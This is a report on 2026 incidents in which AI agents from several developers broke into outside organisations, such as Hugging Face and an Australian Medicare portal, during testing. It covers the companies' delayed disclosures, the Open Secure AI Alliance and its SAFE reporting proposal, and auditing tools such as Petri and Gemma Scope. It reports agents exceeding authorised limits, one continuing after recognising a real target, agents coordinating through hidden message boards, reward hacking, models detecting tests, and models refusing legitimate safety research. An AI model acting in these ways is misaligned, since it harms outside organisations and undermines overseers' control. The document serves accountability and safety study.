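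Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. This is an argument against very short deadlines, since an early explanation can be wrong and people may remember it better than the correction. It is a weaker argument for staying quiet until an investigation ends, because Anthropic's first post contained what the victims and other developers most urgently needed to know, and its mistakes were mainly about why the models had acted as they did.

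### Google's seven weeks of silence

Google's case is the clearest example of a company deciding not to tell the public. At the end of July, Irregular told Google about three break-ins, but Google did not disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google said it had not needed to disclose them because nobody was harmed. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report flaws in its systems.

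The comparison is not very convincing, because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to look, and none of these three companies had invited Google's model, Gemini. Google did notify all three companies and federal authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, so the people best placed to repair the damage had the information, at least by the time the story came out.

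Google also maintained that Gemini had behaved well because it ended each intrusion after recognising the target was real. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, disagreed. He thought the underlying problem was that models were going outside their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks at all.

An earlier announcement by Google probably wouldn't have sped up the repair, because Irregular had fixed the fault before Anthropic first described it on 30 July. Google's silence mainly made it harder for outsiders to check how far the problem had spread. When Irregular published its own account in August, it wrote that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google did not comment until at least three weeks later. Readers in August could reasonably have concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had had such incidents.

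Irregular did not say how many incidents there were or when they happened. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Adding up the developers' own disclosures does not give the number of victims either, because models from more than one company attacked the same website. By contrast, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised activity in its own tests that month, it named the models, counted the incidents and said when it had detected them.

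Google also weakened its defence of Gemini by not saying which version was involved, which leaves outsiders with little information beyond Google's own account. If Gemini reliably stops when it identifies a target as real, that would be useful evidence for other developers, particularly as Claude Opus 4.7 continued in the same situation.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. OpenAI's agent got into a portal run by the agency Services Australia early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). It retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI later said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded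 the incident internally, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, put the delay at 84 days, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. With both events in Australian time, the gap was just under 83 days. OpenAI took at most 54 of those days to notice what its agent had done, and then at least 29 to tell the victim.

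Those 29 days matter more than Google's seven weeks, because only Services Australia could repair its portal and it did not know that anything was wrong. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email. OpenAI's secrecy therefore delayed a solution and left a government system exposed for about a month longer than necessary. A private call to the right person in August would have been enough, and safer than publicly announcing a flaw that still needed repair.

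There is no evidence that OpenAI meant to hide the breach from Australia. According to Albanese, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that its procedures "were not up to scratch here". In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called how it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI had sent its warning to a mailbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which also received hoaxes.

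The government also had delays. The agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. Albanese told the public on 23 September, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported. By then the portal had been offline for eight days.

Some of that last delay seems to have been the victim's choice. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Staff in the minister's office had noticed that OpenAI was about to start reporting incidents more regularly and wanted to know whether this one would be included.

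Two days earlier, OpenAI had published its new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports that left out the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework puts incidents affecting other organisations on a slower track, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". There is a reasonable case for letting a victim investigate before an incident becomes public, but in the meantime readers of the six reports could not tell that OpenAI knew about a more serious incident.

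### The incident that OpenAI allegedly left out

In the same New York Times essay, the former OpenAI researcher makes the more serious accusation that OpenAI did not disclose another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked, and that it pressured employees to limit the investigation into that incident. OpenAI disputes that it pressured employees.

The author does not identify the incident, but *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), an NPR report published by WYSO, describes one that may be the same. Outside researchers found that a group of agents, probably OpenAI's and probably separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, had been on the open internet from May. The agents posted comments on a German website and used it as a message board. The researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about the activity and had never disclosed it. OpenAI did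 not respond to NPR's questions about the website.

If the accusation is true, this case differs from the others in this section because an incident was withheld from legislators who had asked about it. That would be concealment, even though American companies had little legal duty to report such incidents unprompted. By contrast, Google decided on its own that an incident was not worth announcing, and OpenAI was slow to warn Australia.

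But the public evidence falls well short of establishing that. The researchers were outside OpenAI and had to infer what it knew. The people who answer letters from Congress may not know what another team knows, and OpenAI had already had this kind of gap in May and June. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents. More than 15 American states have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and may be able to demand the internal messages that would show who knew.

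## The Open Secure AI Alliance: who joined and who stayed out

Nvidia and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The alliance's members share software for finding flaws in code and keeping AI agents under control. The founders did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the four companies whose models attacked outside organisations in 2026, and none of the four appears to have joined since. Their absence matters more for the alliance's plan to collect incident reports than for its software, which anyone can download.

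### What Nvidia announced

Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says the alliance aims to give defenders AI tools they can inspect, change and run on their own computers, so they don't have to rely on "a few opaque systems". Nvidia's main example was Hugging Face, whose staff turned to an open-weight model in July after commercial models refused to help them analyse the attack.

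The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, joined as a founding member. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) goes further on the same example, claiming that Hugging Face could analyse and fix the problem only because it had open models. That is probably too strong. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own detection system but then lacked a capable model that would not refuse, and OpenAI soon offered one through its trusted access programme. Still, a company under attack may not have time to apply for such a programme, or may not want to send its evidence to somebody else's servers.

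The alliance builds on two of the foundation's existing efforts. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) builds security tools and teaches developers safer practices, and Akrites is a newer initiative. According to Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance*, the main goal is to get better at finding, fixing and responsibly disclosing software flaws.

Most of the planned tools work on an agent's harness, the software around a model that passes it information, lets it use other programs and carries out its actions:

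- Test environments and other enclosed spaces limit what an agent can reach while it works. Nvidia's version, OpenShell, restricts what an agent can see, touch and do.
- Action logs record an agent's steps so that people can reconstruct them later. Nvidia released a research framework called NOOA that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace.
- Identity checks give each agent or program a cryptographic proof of who it is, so that other computers can turn away anything without permission. HPE, a maker of business computers, contributes to two projects of this kind, SPIFFE and SPIRE.
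- Safe file formats store a model's weights in a file that cannot run hidden code when somebody opens it. Hugging Face's Safetensors is the alliance's example.

The founders also mentioned Lightwell and Microsoft's MDASH. IBM and its software subsidiary Red Hat use Lightwell to distribute digitally signed fixes for open-source code. In MDASH, several AI agents look for bugs, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

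Some of these tools might have helped in July. OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software, the kind of flaw that scanners like MDASH look for, and stricter identity checks might have made stolen credentials less useful. Safetensors would not have helped much, because the agents attacked machines that process datasets rather than model files. Better logs might not have helped either, since OpenAI already had the records and its staff let the test continue after an alert in June. The research model's persistence and its tendency to leave messages for other agents came from training, which almost none of these tools affect.

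### The founding members

The list of founders that the Linux Foundation published on launch day has 37 names. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reported 27, and Linuxiac reported more than 40.

| Main role | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Train large models themselves | IBM, Microsoft, Naver, Nous Research, Nvidia, Reflection AI, SK Telecom, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines Lab |
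| Build or host tools for models and agents | Cognition, Hugging Face, LangChain, OpenClaw |
| Sell network or security products | Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, TrendAI |
| Sell data and business software | Adobe, Cloudera, Databricks, Elastic, Palantir, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, Snowflake |
| Make computers, storage, or engineering and chip-design software | Cadence, Dell, HPE, NetApp, Siemens, Synopsys |
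| Maintain open-source software | Linux Foundation, Red Hat |
| Mainly use AI in another business | Capital One, DoorDash |

The groups overlap. Databricks and Snowflake, for instance, have also trained language models. Of the nine in the first row, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, probably best fits the description of a frontier developer.

Membership grew quickly, reaching more than 120 organisations by 4 August, when Amazon joined, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Other model developers on the longer list include Mistral, Cohere, Poolside and EleutherAI, the research group behind the fully open-source model Pythia. On 19 October, the software company GitLab announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it had joined too. Nvidia calls all members "inaugural partners", including those that joined late, so its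 current list no longer shows who was there at the start.

### The absent developers

Five large developers were missing on 27 July: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Amazon joined eight days later. The other four were still missing from Nvidia's list on 25 October, but the list may have been out of date, because it also omitted GitLab, which had announced its membership six days earlier. Google has an indirect connection through Wiz, a cloud security firm that it agreed to buy in 2025 and that joined the alliance after the launch.

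The day after the launch, Muncaster (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that it was unclear why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent. Neither they nor Meta appear to have given a public reason for staying out since then.

The four companies' record elsewhere makes it hard to argue that they dislike openness or won't cooperate with rivals on security. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to an older group, the Coalition for Secure AI, which also includes Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024). In March 2026 the same three were among the companies that gave the Linux Foundation $12.5 million for open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are also in a commercial alliance with Nvidia that the software company ServiceNow set up to help customers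 govern their AI systems, according to The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe*.

A few days before the launch, dozens of companies had signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Meta was among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, Axios reported, while Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's absence from the alliance is consistent with its doubts about open weights, though the company has not said that they are the reason. Such doubts can't explain why Meta, Google and OpenAI also stayed out, since all three signed the letter.

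### What members have to do

Joining the Open Secure AI Alliance requires very little, as far as its public statements show. On its website, in *AI security has to be built in the open*, the alliance invites members to contribute tools, models or research, to work with bodies such as OpenSSF on shared standards, and to help shape guidance for policymakers. It lists no binding duties there, so a company can apparently join, appear on the list and contribute nothing.

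The founders had not settled how the alliance would run when they announced it. Abhas Ricky of Cloudera, one of the founding members, told VKTR that "the operating model is still being developed". He expected open working groups led by the people who maintain the software, with preference for members who could show a working tool. On 2 September Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. The foundation said the new governance would support collaboration across vendors and industries (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

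A proposal of 4 August would ask much more of those who sign up to it. Under the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, members would report any incident in which an AI system got into another organisation's systems without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authority to do so. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the draft timetable:

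1. Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and tell customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data.
2. They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative constraints allow.
4. They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Members would also have to keep the evidence, including the agent's transcript and the credentials it used. Under the draft Axios quotes, a company could explain, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, that its model had mistaken the target for a simulation, but it would still have to report the incident.

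The incidents of 2026 show roughly what these deadlines would change, assuming they run from when a company recognises an incident. Anthropic published six days after finding its first three, well inside the limit. Google would have had to publish a report around the end of August, about three weeks before it confirmed its incidents to the press. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so its confidential report would have been due by the 18th, and it would have had to warn Services Australia long before 10 September. The deadlines would not have shortened the months Anthropic took to notice its incidents.

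But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are outside the alliance. If SAFE had existed in the spring with the alliance's current membership, it could not have required any of the developers responsible for these incidents to report to it. Hugging Face, as a victim, might still have done so. Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the guidelines would have much influence without OpenAI and Anthropic, and that doubt seems justified. The proposal invites any AI developer to take part, so the four could presumably report to SAFE without joining the alliance.

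SAFE is much less open than the alliance's name suggests. The first report to anyone beyond the victim is confidential, and the public gets a factual summary and, later, general recommendations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) uses as its model a NASA system through which people in aviation report safety problems in confidence. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder and told Axios that "cybersecurity experts" should have access to the recorder after an accident. Delangue had asked OpenAI to let the entire research community study its transcripts. Hugging Face then helped draft a scheme that would give them to a smaller group, which suggests that even strong advocates of openness see a use for confidential reporting.

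### Contributions and deliveries

By early December 2026, the alliance had a long catalogue of software but only two notable joint products, one of which was a draft as of the alliance's last update on it.

| Contribution | From | Position |
|---|---|---|
| NOOA, for tracing agents | Nvidia | Code public at launch |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE, identity checks | HPE | Existing projects |
| Safetensors, a safe file format | Hugging Face | Existing format, offered to the PyTorch Foundation |
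| Lightwell, signed repairs | IBM and Red Hat | Existing project |
| MDASH, a flaw scanner | Microsoft | Named at launch; Nvidia did not say whether the code was public |
| Grok Build, a coding agent | SpaceXAI | Code public at launch |
| Weights of the Grok models | SpaceXAI | Planned at launch, with no date |
| Strands Agents and Cedar, for building agents and limiting their permissions | Amazon | Open source, contributed in August |
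| Shieldstral, a safety filter | Mistral | Weights public since 4 August |
| SAFE, incident reporting | Several members | Draft for comment in early September |
| Model Risk Bench, safety tests | Nvidia, Microsoft and others | Public since 1 December |

Nvidia's August post lists a few dozen more tools. Most are members' own projects, and the alliance mainly gathers them in one place. Some are already in use. Uber published parts of a system that reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt through its reasoning to the outcome. The system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 Uber devices. Other entries were plans or unverified claims. Okta, which sells login systems, was still developing its contribution in August. CrowdStrike reported that an Nvidia model it was adapting wrote search queries for security investigations with 96% accuracy, but the figure came from internal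 testing.

Model Risk Bench is the clearest example of members building something together. It combines an agreed list of risks, tests for them, and further training to reduce the risks a developer finds. Cisco, Hugging Face, Reflection and Scale AI are among the other contributors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, has built the list of risks into a public safety index that compares open-weight and closed models. The index uses legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model cannot score well just by refusing everything.

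An index like this helps outsiders check developers' claims about their products, but it can't cover a model that no outsider can use, such as the one behind most of the July attack.

None of these announcements describes a member using another member's tool to stop an attack, or an outside test of how well the tools work together. Linuxiac cautioned at the launch that the alliance was a new initiative, not a finished platform, and that still seemed fair in December.

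### Objections and the alliance's replies

One of Muncaster's objections in the first days was that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The Linux Foundation accepts that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Nvidia replied that closed models carry risks too, because determined attackers will seek out powerful AI wherever it is. It wants developers to combine openness with strong safeguards, rules against misuse, careful testing and fast repairs.

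This reply is incomplete, because safeguards and testing before release do not stop somebody from stripping the safeguards out afterwards, and a developer cannot repair a copy it no longer controls. Cognition, a maker of coding agents, published an evaluation for the alliance which it says shows that further training can reduce the risks of models derived from open ones. That helps companies that want a safe model, but it does not stop other people from making a model unsafe. However, the objection applies to weights, and most of the alliance's contributions are tools, such as a safe file format or an identity check. Publishing these does not give anybody a dangerous model, so a critic of open weights could support most of the contributions.

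Muncaster also pointed to the model makers that had not joined. Part of the alliance's answer is that it does not oppose them. Nvidia wrote that the world needs both open and closed models, and the SAFE draft covers both. This answer is reasonable for the tools, because OpenAI or Google can use open-source software without joining the body that promotes it. It is inadequate for incident reports, because only the company involved can supply them in full.

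The alliance has said least about liability, and its plans contain no rules on who would pay if a member's model or tool contributed to an attack. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a way to learn from incidents without focusing on blame or enforcement, but a company that reports one gets no formal protection from lawsuits or regulators. More than 15 American states are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so a company's lawyers might well advise it not to report an incident. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but this is weak evidence that companies will report incidents, because those with the most to report haven't joined.

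### Commercial interests

Nvidia makes the chips that run both open and closed models. If more organisations run open models on their own machines, Nvidia gains customers and depends less on a few giant ones. Several of the alliance's tools also build on Nvidia's software and models or are designed to work with them. Cisco's system for governing agents is built on Nvidia's OpenShell, Okta is designing its identity tools to work with OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Other companies can change the open code or build around it, but each new tool that uses Nvidia's products still makes them a more natural choice. The Linux Foundation expects open weights to increase competition among chipmakers as well, which would work against Nvidia.

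The alliance wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and it warns that broad restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers. This request also serves the alliance's members, who compete with those providers. But Nvidia has plenty of reasons to stay on good terms with them, including the guarantees it has reportedly given for an OpenAI data centre, which HotHardware mentions.

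OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models. Free security tools built on open models would give some customers less reason to pay for that access. OpenAI reaches defenders through its own cybersecurity platform, Daybreak. On 17 November it announced that NATO would use the platform to review software and investigate suspicious activity, as The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* reported. OpenAI already had partnerships with the EU's cybersecurity agency and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. These deals show that closed models can reach important defenders, although OpenAI decides who gets access. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to closed models and both joined the alliance, so the deals don't show why OpenAI stayed out.

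The largest commercial tie is Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia confirmed the deal on 3 September, the day after the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, and promised to leave the platform open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's report on the December launch still described the purchase as expected.

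The purchase gives readers reason to treat Hugging Face and Nvidia as one voice on openness, at least from September. In Miami in November, when Delangue blamed closed doors for the risks of AI, he headed a company that Nvidia had agreed to buy. The purchase also complicates SAFE. The Linux Foundation named five organisations that helped write the draft: Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Once the sale goes through, Nvidia will own one of the other four. The draft recommends that no single vendor control SAFE's findings. A neutral host makes that easier to arrange, but much will depend on who sits on the body that reads the confidential reports.

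## What each developer has promised and released

Four developers outside the Open Secure AI Alliance had models that broke into other organisations. All four had published free safety tools before the alliance existed. But their stated commitments describe what a company hopes its tools will do for other people and set no amounts or deadlines, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken one. The few promises with dates are about model weights.

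### Anthropic

Anthropic released Petri, its tool for testing how models behave, on 6 October 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, as *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 8 May 2026. At the handover, Anthropic described Petri as part of an effort to build tools that are "open and useful for the whole AI development community". It wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral, which is difficult when a company being tested owns the test.

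Anthropic has used Petri, which is also available to outsiders, on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The first public version lacked a filter for unrealistic tests, although Anthropic had already described using that filter on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), published on 22 January, added 70 new scenarios and defences against models detecting that they are in a test.

A companion tool, Bloom, followed on 19 December 2025. Petri searches widely for bad behaviour, whereas Bloom measures how often and how severely a model shows one behaviour the researcher chooses. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours in 16 models.

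In May 2025 Anthropic had also released circuit-tracing software, which researchers use to follow the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Outsiders can run it on open-weight models such as Google's Gemma but not on Claude, because it needs the model's weights and Anthropic keeps Claude's private. They can use Petri on Claude because it only needs to exchange messages with the model.

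### How Petri tests behaviour

A researcher gives Petri a short description of a situation and gets back a set of conversations with scores. The steps, as Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) and Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describe them, are:

1. The researcher writes a "seed instruction". In one that comes with the tool, a user is at the start of a manic episode without realising it, and the test is whether the model will go along with destructive plans.
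2. A second model, the auditor, acts out the situation. It writes the standing instructions for the model under test (the target), speaks as the user, and makes up any tools and files that the story needs.
3. The target replies, often over dozens of turns. If it refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript. It picks out the key passages first, which makes it less likely to invent details, and then scores the transcript for things like deceiving the user or resisting shutdown.
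5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and improves the instructions.

For the launch, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor, producing 555 conversations with each tested model. The same five then judged every conversation, producing 2,775 scores per tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning.

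Anthropic had an obvious interest in its own model ranking near the top of the table. It used auditors and judges from three companies to reduce bias, and reported slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. It also warned that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they average over many situations not meant to provoke the behaviour being measured.

In the launch tests, target models also sometimes tried to report an invented company to outsiders when its supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic took this as a sign that models respond partly to how a story is told, separately from any ethical reasoning.

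### What outsiders found with Petri

The UK's AI Security Institute used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 act as research assistants inside a frontier developer. The tasks included making another model less inclined to protect itself. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the method, whether the model was helping to change itself, and whether it worked alone.

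The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people who read a sample of the flagged runs judged every one in the sample to be a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice, so the result is only partly reassuring.

The institute first had to improve Petri, whose auditor tended to generate suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. The researchers intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to the company's servers. They used these to reconstruct its tools and built a more realistic setting around them. When shown pairs of transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 picked the one from the original Petri as more test-like 74% of the time. On ordinary tasks, the best model distinguished the simulation from real use with only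 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, largely because the stakes were so high.

This is a good example of outsiders improving a published safety tool. It also shows a drawback of partial openness, because a government institute had to reverse-engineer software that Anthropic's staff could have opened. Petri 3.0, released with the handover, has an add-on called Dish that can run tests inside the real software around a model.

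Developers also differed in what they let the institute read. It had the full written reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. When it reasoned first, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned in 17.1% of cases that it might be in a test, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but this is weak evidence because nobody outside OpenAI could see its reasoning.

Several later studies help show how far to trust Petri's scores. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With reliable auditors and judges, Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores worse than a randomly chosen safe one.

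Small differences are harder to interpret. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare methods of filtering a model's training data, with 1,500 audits per method. The average scores ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04 on a ten-point scale. The researchers concluded that their filter did better than discarding half the data, but did not claim it did better than leaving the data unfiltered.

The set-up can matter more than either of these suggests. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the material they gave the auditor. They used two auditor models and two targets, and ran 20 audits for each combination of models, behaviour and material. One behaviour was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, much as the agents did in July.

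| Auditor and target | No extra material | With a real codebase | With the target's records from a related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The numbers are average scores for reward hacking on a scale of 1 to 10, where higher is worse. Grok 4.5 scored from 1.3 to 9.1, depending on which model tested it and with what material. The codebase may have lowered scores because it made the scenarios more realistic, or because it confined the auditor to a setting that was unlikely to provoke the behaviour. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, obeying harmful requests and giving in to a user's bad ideas.

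The last column is only weak support for publishing transcripts. The records did contain transcripts of the target's past behaviour, but the auditor did nearly as well with only the summary of the test that the transcripts came from, and in a second version of the scenario the transcripts had no clear effect. These were records of routine tests, not of a real break-in, and a model was reading them. Still, the results suggest that handing over transcripts achieves little until somebody works out how to use them.

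Researchers can change an open tool to suit their work. By September 2026 Petri came with 173 seed instructions and 38 scoring categories, including some for traits such as how funny a model is. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of bad behaviour that models pick up from reward hacking, kept only the 101 instructions and eight categories relevant to misbehaviour.

Outside researchers can't fix a closed model's refusal to take part in their tests. Slater and colleagues began with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but replaced it because it refused so often, and ended up using a panel of three open-weight models, all from Chinese developers. OpenAI's filters also blocked many of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to act as auditor in the tests of harmful requests, so the researchers left that model out of the analysis.

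Souly and colleagues had a similar problem outside their tests, when Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text for the study because the research involved deception. Refusals protect against misuse, and Slater and colleagues accept that developers are right to limit access that comes without safeguards. But a published auditing tool is less useful when the best models refuse to run it.

### OpenAI

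OpenAI's main open safety release is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced them on 29 October. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify them. A website owner supplies a policy and a message, and the model returns a label and its reasoning. The owner can change the rules by editing the policy, without training a new model.

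On 24 March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) states OpenAI's belief that "safety and innovation go hand in hand" and that developers need safety tools as well as capable models. OpenAI still labels gpt-oss-safeguard a research preview, and users have to run it on systems they control.

OpenAI made a broader promise in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than they are. It planned to share the results widely and to help make other companies' models safe. The team published some code and papers, but OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. The work had no schedule, so outsiders can't tell how much of it OpenAI failed to deliver.

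The gpt-oss-safeguard models check messages. They don't let anyone examine OpenAI's leading models, whose weights and full reasoning the company withholds. They would also have been little help to anyone studying the July attack, because the missing evidence was the agents' transcripts.

### Google DeepMind and Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says it has published the largest set of tools for looking inside a model. The first Gemma Scope came out on 31 July 2024 and covered two sizes of Gemma 2, one of Google's families of open-weight models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) followed on 19 December and covers every size of Gemma 3. The company hopes researchers will use it to speed up "practical and robust safety interventions" against faults such as invented facts and flattery.

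When Gemma processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the list has 3,584 entries. A single entry is hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated subjects. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation that a model stores more concepts than it has entries, so it has to spread them over overlapping combinations of entries.

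Gemma Scope's main tool, the sparse autoencoder, tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small network that turns the activation *x* into a longer list of "features" *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*f* = JumpReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold. In training, the network adjusts its weights *W* and *b*, and the thresholds, to make this quantity small:

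‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of features in *f* that are not zero)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is a penalty for every feature in use, and λ sets its size. The penalty makes the network describe each activation with only a few of its many thousands of features, and researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable idea.

A researcher would use it like this:

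1. Feed Gemma some text and record the activation at one layer.
2. Run the autoencoder to see which features are active.
3. Look at other texts that activate the same feature and guess what it stands for. One of Google's examples seems to respond to online scams and fraudulent emails.
4. Test the guess by turning the feature up and watching what the model writes. With a set of "pirate" features turned up, Gemma answers a question about its preferences by saying that it likes plundering for treasure.

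McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained autoencoders for all layers of five models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained transcoders, which predict the output of part of a layer from its input and so help researchers follow a calculation from step to step. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Few universities could afford that, so the developer gave outsiders something they could hardly have made themselves.

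Researchers have used the first version to study invented facts, uncover secrets a model had learned to hide, and train safer models. In the work on invented facts, they found features that show whether Gemma recognises a name. By adjusting these features, they could make the model decline a question it could answer, or make up details about somebody it did not recognise.

Other results are less encouraging. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applied an autoencoder with 16,384 features to the smaller Gemma 2 model and looked for features that respond to reasoning. Many candidates seemed to depend on context and not just on particular words. The researchers examined 40 of these and found no genuine reasoning features. They confidently attributed 36 to other things, such as formal sentence structure or specialised vocabulary.

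*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used such features to defend Gemma and Llama models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. Of the features the method picked in Llama, the top one often responded to text about free speech and freedom of assembly, and the researchers could see no pattern in the next. So a feature can help to control a model even when nobody can say what it means, but such a feature is a weak basis for claims about why the model did something.

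Publishing the files doesn't ensure that others will use them correctly. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) used Gemma Scope and a similar set of autoencoders for Meta's Llama. A standard software library did not automatically apply two settings that the Llama autoencoders need. Anyone who missed this would have got meaningless features, so the paper includes the correction.

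Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation still offers both versions. Google withholds the equivalent for Gemini, its commercial model. An autoencoder works only on the model it was trained for, so outsiders can study Gemma in detail but have to guess how much of what they find is true of Gemini. Nobody outside Google could have used Gemma Scope to find out why Gemini broke into three organisations in May 2026.

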